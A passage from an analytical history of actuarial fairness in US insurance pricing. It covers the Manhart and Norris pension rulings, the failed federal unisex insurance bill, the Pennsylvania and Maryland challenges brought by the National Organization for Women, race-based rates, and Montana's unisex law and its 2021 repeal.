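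A new section places a weak duty on actuaries to "consider the potential for unintended bias", and only as far as their assignment makes this appropriate. The draft defines unintended bias as any effect on particular customers that nobody designed the system to produce, which could describe almost any pricing error, and it sets no method or threshold for finding it. The required disclosures do not include bias, so an actuary could consider it, conclude that it was outside the assignment, and report nothing. The draft is stricter about adverse selection, the effect that threatens the insurer. The actuary should assess it and must disclose its impact if it is significant.

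For protected groups, the draft requires actuaries to follow the law and to understand how it defines those groups and treats unintended bias. This may give actuaries little guidance in a state whose law refers back to actuarial principles. The duty would be more specific in states that have begun to write detailed rules for insurers' algorithms. The revision was still unfinished two years later. The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists it among the projects a task force continued to work on during the year.

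### How regulators made the profession keep its own rule

While the board left the 2005 definition in place, the Casualty Actuarial Society tried to retire the older one. In December 2020 its directors voted, without consulting the members, to withdraw three statements of principles on setting rates, estimating reserves and valuing insurers. According to Insurance Journal, the directors argued that the documents were old and overlapped with the newer standards of practice, so actuaries might be unsure which to follow.

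The loudest objections came from outside the industry. J. Robert Hunter, a consumer advocate, feared that the withdrawal would allow price optimization, in which an insurer adjusts prices according to how customers shop. Suppose two drivers each have an expected cost of $600, but one compares quotes every year and the other has renewed without looking for a decade. If an insurer charges the first driver $600 and the second $690, the extra $90 reflects the second driver's loyalty rather than any difference in risk. Critics argue that the practice hurts poor people and people of colour, who tend to shop around less because they may have fewer companies to choose from.

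Principle 4 helped these critics because it tied the final price to expected cost. Hunter said that consumer advocates had used the society's principles for decades in disputes over insurers' rate filings, and had found them very effective. Under the principle, as under Washington's title insurance law, a rate is acceptable if it is a sound estimate of cost. To use the principle against a rate, as advocates did, or to reject the $690 premium, a regulator or advocate has to read that "if" as "only if", which is stronger than the grammar supports. Both readings have been common, and they help different parties.

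The Casualty Actuarial and Statistical Task Force, a group of state regulators, wrote to the directors in support of the principles. It pointed out that a generation of actuaries had relied on them, and that the withdrawal came at a bad time, when critics were publicly questioning whether some of the traits insurers used were related to risk. Regulators also valued the brevity of the statement on rates, which ran to five pages, while the equivalent guidance was scattered over many standards. Standard No. 12 has a similar sentence about cost, but it describes when rates are equitable and does not require actuaries to make them so.

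The directors received 16 comments for and against, and on April 1, 2021 they confirmed their decision. They offered to work on a document combining the relevant standards, and asked the American Academy of Actuaries to write a similar practice note. The Academy's president replied that practice notes were not meant to interpret standards or codify accepted practice. Meanwhile, the regulators' national association was considering its own principles, and the task force scheduled a meeting for May 11 to discuss only the withdrawal. On May 7 the directors restored the statement on rates for use in the United States, but not the other two statements. A staff actuary confirmed that the society had wanted to settle the matter before the meeting.

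At that meeting the society's president, Jessica Leong, denied that price optimization had played any part in the decision, which she described as an effort "to clean up shop". Nothing in the public record contradicts her, and the society withdrew three documents at once, which fits a tidying exercise better than a plan to free one pricing method. Whatever the motive, the withdrawal removed a principle that had served insurers when their critics wanted prices to ignore cost differences, but that became an obstacle once insurers could earn more by charging loyal customers above cost.

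The regulators succeeded because they were united and could credibly threaten to write a replacement. They were also defending a text they did not control. Washington's legislature had copied Principle 4 into its title insurance law, so a vote by the society's directors could not remove it from there. California's rules refer reviewers to the society's principles, which leaves the state more exposed to changes the society makes. One participant in the May meeting wanted regulators to adopt their own principles, beyond the reach of "the unilateral decisions of a private organization". Another consumer advocate, Birny Birnbaum, asked the society to make its public policy work more open. The regulators put off deciding whether to write their own rules.

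### Where the definition came from

Historians disagree about why insurers held this idea of fairness. Ochigame, relying on Horan, treats it as a defence that the industry spread in the 1970s against civil rights and feminist critics. A Jotwell review of Horan's later book, *Insurance Era*, likewise dates its use as a justification for discrimination to the mid-1970s. Horan's dissertation traces the idea back to competition after the Second World War, when companies that sold through their own employees undercut those that relied on shared rates and independent agents. The undercut companies responded by dividing customers into finer classes and charging preferred customers less, which computers made easier. Insurers presented finer classes as fairer, and in an anticommunist period they played down the part of their business that redistributed money.

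Krippner looks much further back, to the mutual aid clubs that preceded commercial insurance. Members of English friendly societies all paid the same contribution, so the clubs tried to admit only people with similar risks, and often excluded miners and the old. In 1697 Daniel Defoe advised organisers to group sailors with sailors and soldiers with soldiers. Commercial insurers also sorted people by risk but covered many groups within one company. They collected premiums in advance for a common fund, so if one customer paid less, another had to pay more. In Krippner's view, the insurers' concern about subsidies grew out of this arrangement.

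Krippner accepts that political power explains why insurers won, but says it does not explain why they fought so hard. Banks were at least as influential, yet gave up sex as a factor in lending with little resistance. Krippner argues that lenders add up points for separate traits and can drop one fairly easily, whereas insurers build classes of people who share several traits and would have to rebuild every class to remove one.

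The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. *Industry Warriors* (Bunker, 2014) describes a system that Arthur Hunter, the chief actuary of New York Life, promoted in 1911. Underwriters using it added and subtracted points for each of an applicant's traits. Krippner reports that life insurers sorted customers by age, sex and smoking before adjusting for anything else, so the argument may still hold for those main factors. Lenders also gave in only partly, since the scorecard seller Fair, Isaac & Company fought to protect its statistical method. Insurers may have resisted harder because their factors were more difficult to separate from their method.

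The evidence about motive is limited on both sides. Krippner draws heavily on court briefs and trade publications, and defends taking them at face value because they reveal a consistent view of discrimination. But lawyers write briefs to win cases, and insurers may have priced by sex for reasons other than those they argued in court. Advertising is similarly weak evidence for Horan's side, because a company can promote an idea it also believes.

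Insurers most likely inherited the practice of sorting by risk and turned it into a general theory of fairness when they had to defend it. They did not invent the definition in the 1970s, since Krippner cites a 1959 article for the view that price differences are unfair only when they do not rest on cost. *Insurance, Big Data and Changing Conceptions of Fairness*, a 2020 study of the Casualty Actuarial Society's proceedings, argues that actuaries moved gradually over the twentieth century from a collective idea of fairness towards fitting each premium to an individual's risk. But the profession's main written statements of the definition date from 1980 onward, after the attacks had begun, and the standards board gave public scrutiny as one reason for the first Standard No. 12.

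## The American dispute over unisex rates, 1978 to 1997

Actuarial fairness was well established in state insurance codes, but federal employment law did not mention it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" in pay or conditions because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Pensions count as pay, and many employers and their insurers used separate life-expectancy tables for men and women. Supreme Court rulings in 1978 and 1983 outlawed this practice, but only for employers. Women's organisations then tried to extend the rule to insurers, first in Congress and later in state courts, and mostly failed.

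### Manhart and the individual

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund for about 10,000 men and 2,000 women. Men and women with the same age, salary and length of service received the same monthly pension, but the Department took 14.84% more from women's pay because women lived a few years longer on average. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the larger deductions violated Title VII.

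Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, accepted the Department's statistics but objected that they described a group, whereas Title VII protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and these women took home less pay throughout their careers but would get nothing extra in retirement. Stevens wrote that even a true generalisation about women could not justify disadvantaging a woman it did not fit.

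The Department replied that nobody can identify those women in advance, so without the extra charge men would subsidise women. Stevens answered that fairness between groups was a matter for Congress, which had already ruled out classification by sex. The Department's argument would also have justified charging by race, since a white baby in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9. Group insurance already contains many subsidies that few people notice. Unmarried workers, for example, help to pay for the pensions of married workers, who tend to live longer, and Stevens wrote that "nothing more than habit makes one 'subsidy' seem less fair than the other". The Department itself charged men and women equally for a death benefit, which is worth less to people who live longer, so by its own idea of fairness it was overcharging women for that benefit.

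The Department also claimed that it had classified workers by longevity, not sex. This mattered because the Equal Pay Act of 1963 allows pay differences based on "any other factor other than sex". Stevens quoted a lower-court judge's reply: "Sex is exactly what it is based on." The contribution rates matched workers' sex exactly but their lifespans only roughly.

Proving a difference in cost did not help the Department either. A seller accused of illegal price discrimination between business customers can defend itself by showing that they cost different amounts to serve. Title VII has no such defence, and Congress had rejected a proposal to put one in the Equal Pay Act, so even an accurate actuarial table could not justify unequal contributions. Supporters of the Department warned of adverse selection, because men could find better pensions elsewhere. But the plan had charged equal contributions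 since 1975, and the Department reported no losses from adverse selection. Stevens presumed that few people would leave a job over one slightly overpriced benefit.

Chief Justice Burger's dissent contains the best answer to the argument about individuals. An employer cannot refuse women heavy work because women are weaker on average, since a particular woman can show that she is strong enough, but she cannot show how long she will live before her pension has to be priced. Burger concluded that using statistics for her group treats her as individually as possible. He was right about this difference between pensions and hiring, but it does not explain why the group has to be women. Burger called sex the only objective feature an employer could rely on. Yet a footnote to the main opinion cites figures from around 1950 in which married 20-year-old men could expect to live ten years longer than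 divorced ones, which is wider than the gap between the sexes that the Department used to charge women more.

Stevens limited the ruling, writing that Congress had not "intended to revolutionize the insurance and pension industries". An employer could still set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension available on the open market. It could also consider the number of women in its workforce when estimating a plan's total cost. The Court refused to order refunds because administrators could reasonably have thought the extra charge was lawful, and because unexpected debts might endanger pension funds.

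### Norris and the meaning of equal value

Arizona's pension plan for state employees resembled the arrangement that Stevens had allowed. Employees could put part of their pay into the plan and, when they retired, take a lump sum, a fixed number of payments or an annuity, which is a monthly income for life. Men and women contributed on the same terms, but every insurer the state had selected paid women smaller annuities. One calculated a woman's payments as if she were a man six years younger. Nathalie Norris, a member of the plan, sued in 1978, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in her favour by five votes to four in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983).

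Arizona argued that men and women received policies of equal value, because women's smaller payments would continue for longer. Justice Marshall replied that this was true only if an employer was allowed to use sex to predict how long someone would live, which was the question the Court had to decide.

A simplified example shows the circularity. Suppose a man and a woman each retire with $120,000, men live for another 15 years on average and women for 18, and the money earns no interest. With separate tables, the man receives $8,000 a year and the woman $6,667, and each policy is worth $120,000. A unisex table for equal numbers of men and women assumes 16.5 years for everyone, so by that table the same payments are worth $132,000 for the man and $110,000 for the woman. As in the earlier example of car insurance and mileage, the policies come out equal in value when they are measured with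 the same classes the insurer used to set the payments.

Arizona also pointed out that private companies, not the state, calculated the annuities. Marshall held the state responsible because it had chosen the companies and contracted with them. The state had asked bidders to quote separate rates for men and women, whereas the University of Minnesota had persuaded two insurers to use neutral tables. Marshall added that insurers could still sell annuities priced by sex. Norris had not sued an insurer, and the case concerned only "an employment practice". A different majority limited the remedy to benefits from future contributions.

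Justice Powell, writing for the four dissenters, warned that the ruling could hurt the people it was meant to help. After losing in the lower courts, Arizona had stopped offering annuities. An employee who wanted one had to withdraw her savings, pay tax on the whole amount and buy a policy on the open market, probably at a price based on her sex. Powell cited a Labor Department estimate that equalising future pensions would cost at least $85 million to $93 million a year nationally. The cost would rise to between $428 million and $676 million if employers had to raise women's benefits to the level of men's. For comparison, private and public pension funds held more than $400 billion in 1976.

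*Unisex and Risk Classification* (1983), the Society of Actuaries' record of a panel discussion held a few months after the ruling, contains a related argument about competition. William David Smith, a consulting actuary, imagined that Norris had a brother, Nate, and that each had $100,000. Before the ruling, she could buy an annuity of $800 a month and he could buy one of $1,000. An insurer that had to treat them equally would offer both $800, because it could not be sure that any men would buy. Nate would then take his cash to another company and get $1,000, while his sister would still get $800.

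Smith acknowledged that the tax on lump sums complicated the example. His prediction also holds only if other insurers keep pricing by sex, which a law covering every insurer would prevent.

### The bill to cover every insurer

Congress was already considering such a law. A Senate committee had approved an earlier version by nine votes to two shortly before the previous Congress ended. In January 1983 Representative John Dingell introduced H.R. 100, the Nondiscrimination in Insurance Act, and the Senate considered a similar bill, S. 372. At the state level, California had since 1981 required some insurance rates and benefits to differ by sex if valid data supported the difference, while Montana had passed a ban on such differences that would take effect in 1985.

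*Ending Sex Discrimination in Insurance* (McCluskey, 1984), a law-journal note in favour of the House bill, quotes the bill's main provisions. They would have barred insurers from varying their rates, benefits or terms because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and from relying on "any statistical table" to justify doing so. The second rule would have removed actuarial fairness as a defence, even for an insurer with perfect statistics.

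*Comparison of Estimates of Effects of Fair Insurance Practices Act* (1984), a report by Congress's General Accounting Office, notes that the Senate bill applied to existing contracts as well as new ones. The bill also had a "topping-up" rule, which barred insurers from achieving equality by cutting anyone's benefits. In the annuity example, an insurer would have had to raise the woman's payments from $6,667 to $8,000, although it had collected only enough money for the lower amount. This was the easiest part of the bill to attack. The Supreme Court had shared the concern about unfunded benefits in both pension cases, when it refused to make employers pay retroactively.

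Insurers also objected to the principle of unisex rates. George Bernstein, who testified for several insurers and a teachers' pension fund, told a House subcommittee that equal monthly payments over women's longer lives would amount to "a gift". McCluskey replied that women wanted equal treatment and that much of the difference in life expectancy came from the way people lived. Even if she was right, men as a group would pay for part of women's pensions under unisex annuities, and women would pay for part of men's cover under unisex life insurance. Whether these transfers are unfair depends on whether sex is an acceptable way to group people, which was the matter in dispute. Insurers also argued that Congress had left insurance regulation to the states. The bill's drafters had tried to meet this objection by giving state authorities the first opportunity to enforce the law.

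The most damaging argument against the bill concerned car insurance. Young women had fewer accidents than young men and paid less, so equal rates would probably raise their premiums. Representative Matthew Rinaldo said a 23-year-old woman would pay between $361 and $674 more a year. The National Organization for Women (NOW), the bill's leading supporter, answered that insurers already overcharged most women. According to Krippner, NOW argued that women had fewer accidents at every age but received a discount only until they were 25. NOW believed this was mainly because women drove less, so it wanted insurers to price by mileage. It estimated that women would save $1 billion a year on car insurance once the overcharges ended.

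This was a good argument for mileage pricing but a weaker one for the bill, which banned the use of sex without requiring anything in its place. NOW expected competition to push insurers towards better rating factors. A young woman could be fairly sure of losing her discount, while the benefits depended on whether insurers adopted those factors.

### How the bill failed

Not all insurers opposed the bill at first. The American Council of Life Insurance, the life insurers' trade body, feared that Congress would pass the bill with the topping-up rule, so its board agreed to accept unisex rates for future policies if Congress dropped the retroactive provisions.

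Barbara Lautzenheiser thought the council had given in too early. She was a senior vice president of the insurer Phoenix Mutual and, in 1983, president of the Society of Actuaries. She told the society's panel that her conversations in Congress suggested the bill could still be beaten. She and John Gummere led a challenge with Phoenix Mutual's backing, and the council called a special meeting. The council then withdrew its general support for unisex rates and offered only to write the *Norris* ruling into statute for future contributions.

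At about the same time, 14 insurers formed the Committee for Fair Insurance Rates and raised money for a direct-mail campaign to get voters to write to their own members of Congress. The campaign first targeted the House committee, which decided not to take up the bill. When Senator Bob Packwood called a Senate committee meeting at a week or two's notice, the campaign was already targeting that committee too. A motion to permanently shelve the bill failed by six votes to seven. The senators then voted to wait for a study by the General Accounting Office, and the delay had much the same effect as shelving the bill. Supporters in the House began to count votes again after the summer, but the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner and Congress turned to defence.

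Lautzenheiser was describing her own campaign to sympathetic colleagues, so she may have exaggerated its influence. She also said that most members of Congress preferred not to vote on the issue. But her account is useful evidence of how the campaign's leaders saw the risks. She worried, among other things, that some insurers might adopt unisex rates voluntarily, because Congress could then tell the others, "They did it and if they can do it, you can do it." Voluntary adoption would have weakened the industry's claim that equal rates were unworkable. Lautzenheiser said that she was speaking for herself and not as the society's president, but she urged the actuaries in the room to get their companies to lobby.

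The House committee returned to the bill in 1984. It removed the retroactive provisions and then voted 24 to 18 for an amendment from Representative W. J. Tauzin that exempted policies people bought individually, including most car and life insurance. The committee approved the amended bill, but two of the bill's sponsors, Barbara Mikulski and James Florio, voted against it. Congress never passed the bill.

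The victory in *Norris* had also weakened the case for legislation. Supporters could previously argue that women would get equal pensions in return for higher car and life premiums, but the Court had now given women equal pensions from their employers without a new law. Women who bought their own health or disability insurance often paid more than men and would have gained from the rest of the bill, so opponents exaggerated when they claimed that it would only cost women money.

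### Two estimates of what women paid

Each side supported its case with an estimate of how sex-based insurance pricing affected a typical woman over her lifetime. NOW calculated that she paid $15,732 more than a man for the same policies. The Insurance Services Office, which compiled data and standard risk classes for insurers, calculated that she paid $8,455 less. The General Accounting Office compared the two estimates. In the table, a positive figure means that women paid more.

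| Type of insurance | NOW | Insurance Services Office |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $6,662 | $0 |
| Disability | $4,854 | $0 |
| Life insurance and pension | $5,856 | –$3,210 |
| Car | –$1,640 | –$5,245 |
| Total | $15,732 | –$8,455 |

The GAO found that the gap arose mostly because the two organisations had made different assumptions about how women were insured. NOW assumed that a woman bought her own health and disability insurance, which usually cost women more than men. The insurers assumed that she was covered by a group plan, where men and women already paid the same. Most women were in group plans, but about 16% of those with private health insurance, and perhaps 26% of those with disability insurance, had policies priced by sex. The insurers' figure of zero left these women out. If NOW's figure for health insurance is averaged over all privately insured women, it falls from $6,662 to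 roughly $1,070.

Each side also chose the type of pension that supported its case. NOW used a private annuity that paid women less, and the insurers used an employer's plan with equal benefits. Both assumed a woman with $100,000 of life insurance, although about half of adult women had no individual policy and the rest averaged about $10,000 of cover. With a $10,000 policy, the difference between men's and women's premiums from age 35 to 65 was about $535, compared with the insurers' figure of more than $3,000. NOW's annuity was also inflated, at $1,000 a month when the average was $142.

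The car insurance estimates depended heavily on assumptions about marriage. Insurers based the premium on the riskiest person who drove the car, so a wife who shared a car with her husband usually lost the women's discount. NOW assumed that the woman married at 25, while the insurers assumed that she was still the only driver of her car at 65, even though the average woman had married by 22. This difference accounted for $1,365 of the $3,605 gap between the two estimates. Another $1,434 came from the basic premium, which NOW put at $200 and the insurers at about $375, and the remaining $806 came from a discount for good students.

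The General Accounting Office concluded that each side had defined "typical" in a way that helped its own case, and staff from the two organisations generally did not dispute its findings. The word could refer to most women, an average over all women, or women whose policies were priced by sex, and none of these is obviously the right choice.

Neither total measured the bill's effect, because a unisex premium would probably fall between the old prices for men and women, so no woman would gain or lose the full difference. The effect also depended on a woman's family. A mother whose teenage sons drove her car would generally save money under unisex rates, while a single woman in her twenties would generally pay more. The auditors doubted that anyone could reliably predict the effect on a particular woman, because nobody knew how insurers would change their risk classes.

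### Pennsylvania and the missing mileage data

After the bill failed, the campaign depended largely on state law, which had no equivalent of Title VII. Krippner has reconstructed two of the main cases, chiefly from NOW's files, so the challengers' reasoning is better documented than the insurers' private deliberations.

In Pennsylvania, the parents of a 17-year-old boy had challenged the higher rates for young men, and a ruling was about to stop insurers from using sex to set car insurance prices. In 1986 the state branch of the National Organization for Women tried to delay the change until insurers had to price by mileage. It filed a complaint against State Farm, three other insurers and the Insurance Services Office. It argued that without mileage pricing, young women would have to help pay for young men's accidents, as older women already did for older men's.

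Many potential supporters thought NOW had sided with the insurers. The state's insurance commissioner complained that NOW wanted to use "mileage as a surrogate for gender". NOW replied that, on the contrary, insurers used sex as a surrogate for mileage.

NOW relied on a national survey by the U.S. Department of Transportation, which indicated that men drove about twice as many miles as women. NOW argued that men also had about twice as many accidents at every age. The insurers responded with their own data, which showed a much smaller difference in mileage. These data came from questionnaires that asked customers to guess how far they would drive in the coming year, and even the insurers acknowledged that such guesses were unreliable. But the insurers cared more that the data described their own customers than about the quality of the survey.

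NOW suggested that insurers use odometer readings to set prices by actual mileage. The state insurance department objected that insurers had no such data and would have to collect it first. NOW pointed out that, by this reasoning, the department could never order insurers to use a rating factor they had not already chosen. A State Farm actuary testified that if men and women drove differently and this affected claims, the company's rates would reflect it. Under questioning, he conceded that someone would first have to suspect a difference and look for it.

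In 1988 a Pennsylvania court upheld the commissioner's rejection of the complaint. It accepted that women drove less and had fewer accidents on average, but found that NOW had not connected either fact to the insurers' losses. The objection was reasonable, because two groups can differ in mileage and accidents without the first difference causing the second, and a national survey may not represent a particular company's customers. But proving the connection required odometer readings matched to claims. Only the insurers had the claims, and they had not collected the readings, which the department would not make them do.

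Pennsylvania therefore stopped using sex to set car insurance prices but did not replace it with mileage. Young women lost their discount, as opponents of the federal bill had predicted.

### Equitable and the claim to classify by longevity

The Maryland case began in the mid-1970s, when the state's human relations commission challenged the life insurer Equitable for pricing by sex. NOW's legal fund joined in 1990. Women paid less than men for life insurance, but NOW claimed that the discount reflected only three of the roughly six years by which women outlived men. It also opposed sorting by sex in principle, even where women seemed to benefit.

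Equitable repeated the argument that had failed in *Manhart*. It said that it classified people by longevity, not sex, and longevity happened to differ between men and women. To support this, it began an experiment with other factors, including cholesterol, liver function, driving record and dangerous hobbies. It promised to stop using sex as a factor if the results showed no significant difference between men's and women's death rates.

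The challengers replied that Equitable used these factors only to adjust prices within classes it had already divided by sex. A 1986 order in the case had found that sex was still "the determinative factor" in Equitable's rates. NOW and the state commission argued that the company could not use figures already divided by sex to justify dividing them that way.

That goes slightly too far. If men and women with the same health, habits and driving record still die at different rates, also knowing their sex improves predictions of mortality, and an insurer needs separate figures for each sex to find out whether the rates differ. But Equitable's test could not show whether a scheme that left out sex would have worked nearly as well. The result also depended on which other factors the company chose to measure, since any cause of death it left out could appear in the data as a difference between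 men and women.

Sex also had a statistical advantage over most other rating factors. Krippner cites a rule of thumb that a risk class needs at least 10,000 people for a reliable estimate. Sex divides customers into two large groups, whereas five yes-or-no health factors would produce 32 groups and require at least 320,000 customers, or far more if some combinations were rare. Insurers also had decades of death records sorted by sex but few records for most alternatives. Anyone who proposed a new factor would have had to wait until a company had collected the data and enough of its customers had died to give a reliable estimate.

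The challengers' best substitute for Title VII was the Equal Rights Amendment in Maryland's constitution. In February 1997 a Maryland tribunal ruled that the amendment did not apply to Equitable. The amendment restricts the state, and the tribunal held that regulating insurance did not turn a private company's prices into state action. NOW's lawyers reluctantly decided that they could not afford another appeal. The case ended after more than 20 years without a final decision on whether Equitable was classifying its customers by longevity or by sex.

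## What happened where law overrode the actuarial test

Lawmakers and courts have sometimes forbidden insurers to use a trait even though it helps predict cost. Massachusetts did this for race in 1884, Montana for sex and marital status in 1983, and the European Union's highest court for sex in 2011. Insurers usually warned that a ban would raise prices for the people its supporters wanted to help, or drive companies out of the market. Supporters expected bans to end an overcharge and push insurers towards better rating factors. Both sides were partly right, but few of the available comparisons separate the effect of a ban from other changes at the time.

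### Equal rates for Black customers

The race laws mainly affected industrial insurance, small life policies with premiums of a few cents a week that agents collected door to door. Heen (2009), in *Ending Jim Crow Life Insurance Rates*, recounts that Prudential and Metropolitan, two of the largest sellers, at first charged Black and white customers the same. In 1881 Prudential cut the benefits on Black adults' policies by a third for the same weekly premium, which made each dollar of cover 50% more expensive. Metropolitan, which had stopped insuring Black people, resumed later that year on similar terms.

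The Massachusetts law of 1884 barred any distinction by race in premiums or benefits, and accurate mortality figures were no defence. Insurers could still judge an applicant's health, but if a company rejected a Black applicant, it had to provide on request a doctor's certificate that the refusal was based solely on health and life expectancy, judged by the same standards as for a white applicant. Connecticut, Ohio, New York, Michigan and Minnesota had passed similar laws by 1895, and New Jersey followed in 1902. Rhode Island also passed one but soon repealed it.

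None of these laws could make a company seek out Black customers. Insurers protested against the Massachusetts law without success, then stopped soliciting Black customers in the state. As other states passed similar laws, most companies, including Metropolitan, told their agents not to solicit Black customers there either. Prudential stopped soliciting them anywhere in the country, although it still accepted those who applied. When a company sells door to door, telling agents not to call on people is not very different from refusing to sell to them, and the doctor's certificate did not help people who never applied.

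Sales figures from John Hancock, another large industrial insurer, suggest how much withholding agents' commissions could reduce sales to Black customers. According to an expert witness for the company in a later lawsuit, it never had separate rates for Black customers. But until about 1953 it did not solicit them, and it paid agents no commission on their policies. Up to 1967, the company sold roughly 70 million industrial policies, about 550,000 of them to Black customers. About 400,000 of those 550,000 were sold from 1954 onward, though rising incomes may explain part of the increase. John Hancock's practice was not limited to states with race-rate laws, so these figures don't measure the effect of the laws.

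Metropolitan kept selling to Black customers at higher rates where this was legal, and required a full medical examination each time. In 1894 it decided that with such careful selection it could charge everyone the same, and its agents began soliciting again in the states that required equal rates. In 1907 the data behind a new set of mortality tables showed much higher death rates among Black policyholders. The company created a separate line of policies for "substandard" risks. Black customers could still buy a standard policy at the equal price the laws required, but the agent earned no commission for issuing it and so had a reason not to sell it.

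Most large insurers gave up explicit race-based rates only after the Second World War. Metropolitan equalised rates on some new policies in 1948, and by the early 1960s the industry had approved mortality tables that combined the races. Heen attributes the change largely to the civil rights movement and the discrediting of racial science, since courts and new federal statutes mostly did not force it. Black policyholders still died younger on average than white policyholders, but both groups were living longer, so companies could equalise prices while lowering them for everyone.

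In 1983 a witness for the life insurers' trade body testified that dropping race had a "minimal" effect on premium rates overall, and that Black customers' rates had come down (Montana Senate Business and Industry Committee, *Minutes of the Meeting*, 1983). He also confirmed that the industry had protested the change at the time. This is reassuring about equal prices, but it comes from a period when the racial gap in mortality had narrowed. In the 1880s the gap was much larger, and insurers responded mainly by avoiding Black customers.

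### Montana's prices before and after 1985

The senators were considering a bill to ban the use of sex and marital status in every kind of insurance and pension plan. Supporters said total costs would stay the same. Otherwise both sides made much the same predictions as in Congress about better rating factors and young women's car insurance. The legislature passed the bill but delayed it until October 1985, partly to give insurers time to update their tables.

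Early in 1987, Montana's insurance department asked the 25 companies that sold the most life, health and car insurance in the state for their prices before and after the law took effect. The Montana Senate Business and Industry Committee's *Minutes of the Meeting* (1987) reproduce the results. The table gives the average change for each type of customer.

| Policy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Car, driver aged 20 | +49% | –16% |
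| Car, married couple with a driver aged 16 | +33% (daughter) | –8% (son) |
| Term life, aged 30 | +10% | +4% |
| Whole life, aged 30 | +15% | –3% |
| Health, aged 25 | –16% | +22% |
| Health, aged 40 | –13% | +28% |

Premiums moved in the direction each side had predicted for its favourite example. Young women paid more for car insurance, and women who bought their own health insurance paid less. Relatively few people were in either position. Women under 25 made up about 8% of Montana's drivers, and a supporter of repeal estimated that only 3.2% of the population had health policies that the law affected.

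Part of the difference between 49% and 16% is arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that insurers used the law to raise their income. State Farm had charged a 20-year-old man $614 and a woman of the same age $331. It now charged both $480, close to the midpoint of the old prices. The two changes were similar in dollars, but her premium rose by 45% while his fell by 22% because she had started from a lower price.

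Other companies did not set their new price near the midpoint of the old ones. The Automobile Insurance Company of Hartford had charged young men $656 and young women $343, and afterwards it charged both $654. However, it also raised the price for a 40-year-old man by 24%, from $215 to $267, which the end of pricing by sex does not obviously explain. If young drivers' prices included the same general increase, their new price would have been about $527 without it, not far above the old midpoint of $500. This adjustment is rough because the law also ended discounts for married people, which may have affected older drivers' prices.

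The survey has the same problem throughout, because it compares prices before and after the law without a comparison group that the law did not affect. The department estimated that other causes had raised car premiums by an average of 12%. The survey also cannot separate the effect of banning the use of sex from the effect of banning the use of marital status. The department thought young married couples had the largest increases, and a Farmers Insurance agent put theirs at 45% in testimony recorded by the Montana Legislature.

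Robert Hunter, the consumer advocate who later defended the Casualty Actuarial Society's principles, supported the law and looked for a better comparison in neighbouring states. The average car premium rose by 47.8% in Montana between 1984 and 1985, compared with 4% to 8% in Idaho, South Dakota and Wyoming, and it fell in North Dakota. Insurers' profits in these states were broadly similar. Hunter concluded that companies had engaged in "political ratemaking" to warn other states against unisex rates.

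The comparison with neighbouring states was sensible, but the timing is a problem for Hunter's conclusion. The law was in force for only the last three months of 1985, so it could explain a 47.8% rise in the annual average only if companies had raised prices before it took effect or very steeply afterwards. State Farm testified that its overall rates in Montana had risen just 3% since the law began. The insurance department was poorly placed to settle the matter because one half-time employee reviewed all the car insurers' rate filings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Once-predictable insurance field challenged on three fronts* reported later in 1987 that the state was looking into whether the increases were legal.

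Insurers withdrew some products, but the market did not collapse. Aetna stopped selling individual health policies in Montana on the day the law took effect. Seven of the 14 life insurers in the survey reduced their range, and the total number of products on offer fell by about 37%. Washington National, which went from 47 products to 5, accounted for more than half of the net reduction. An insurance agent testified that people on low incomes could no longer find disability cover. Supporters of the law replied that hundreds of life insurers remained in the state and that affordable disability policies were still available.

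Supporters had also hoped for better rating factors, but they did not get them, at least at first. Marcia Youngman, who ran the insurance project of the state's main women's lobby, told the senators that insurers had not introduced new factors to replace sex and marital status. Eighteen months was a short time to collect new data, and an insurer that wanted to price by mileage in Montana would have had to build a system for a state with a third of 1% of the country's insurance business.

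### How Montana restored the actuarial test

Opponents challenged the law in almost every session of the legislature, according to Claims Journal (2013). Insurance Journal later reported that Governor Ted Schwinden vetoed a repeal in the late 1980s because he thought the state constitution prohibited this kind of sex discrimination. The opponents succeeded in April 2021, when Governor Greg Gianforte signed House Bill 379, which applied from January 2022. NAIFA, a national association of insurance agents and advisers, says its Montana chapter helped write the bill.

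The Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 379* (2021) left the ban on discrimination in place but added an exemption that shields insurers. An insurer does not violate the ban if it sets premiums by "accepted ratemaking methodologies based on sex or marital status", except where federal health insurance rules forbid this. The exemption does not specify who must have accepted the methods, so a court would probably turn to regulators and actuaries. The bill's title describes the use of tables based on sex or marital status as "nondiscriminatory".

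Downing (2021), the state's insurance commissioner, argued in *House Bill 379* that the old law had inflated women's premiums, particularly for life and car insurance. The Consumer Federation of America, which had opposed the repeal, then obtained prices from four large car insurers for men and women who were otherwise identical. Sommers-Flanagan and Glanz, who work for the law firm that challenged the repeal, report in *Litigating Sex-Based Discrimination in Insurance* that Farmers and Progressive charged women 8% to 17% more, Liberty Mutual charged men 22% more, and GEICO charged both the same.

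These figures compare women with men after the repeal, so they do not show whether women paid more or less than before. They do count against the claim that pricing by sex reliably makes car insurance cheaper for women. Insurers in one small state disagreed about which sex should pay more, although differences in their customers or other rating factors may explain this.

Unlike the challengers in Maryland, those in Montana could rely on a state constitution that expressly forbids sex discrimination by private companies as well as by the state. The Montana First Judicial District Court's *Order* (2026) nevertheless upheld the repeal in March 2026, without deciding whether pricing by sex is constitutional. The challengers had attacked the law as a whole, so they had to prove it invalid in every application. The law also covers marital status, which the constitution does not list, so the state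 needed only a rational reason for allowing its use. Judge Mike Menahan found one in evidence that married drivers cost insurers less, which defeated the whole challenge.

The evidence on marriage was about correlation. An actuary for the state's insurance commissioner testified that married people drive slightly more than single people but take fewer risks. The challengers' expert objected that a rating factor should relate to driving behaviour that customers can change. Menahan replied that this did not address whether marital status was linked to risk. The Montana State Auditor's *State Auditor James Brown successfully defends the constitutionality of HB 379* (2026) celebrates the ruling as also defending pricing by sex, but that question is still open.

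### The European exception for accurate data

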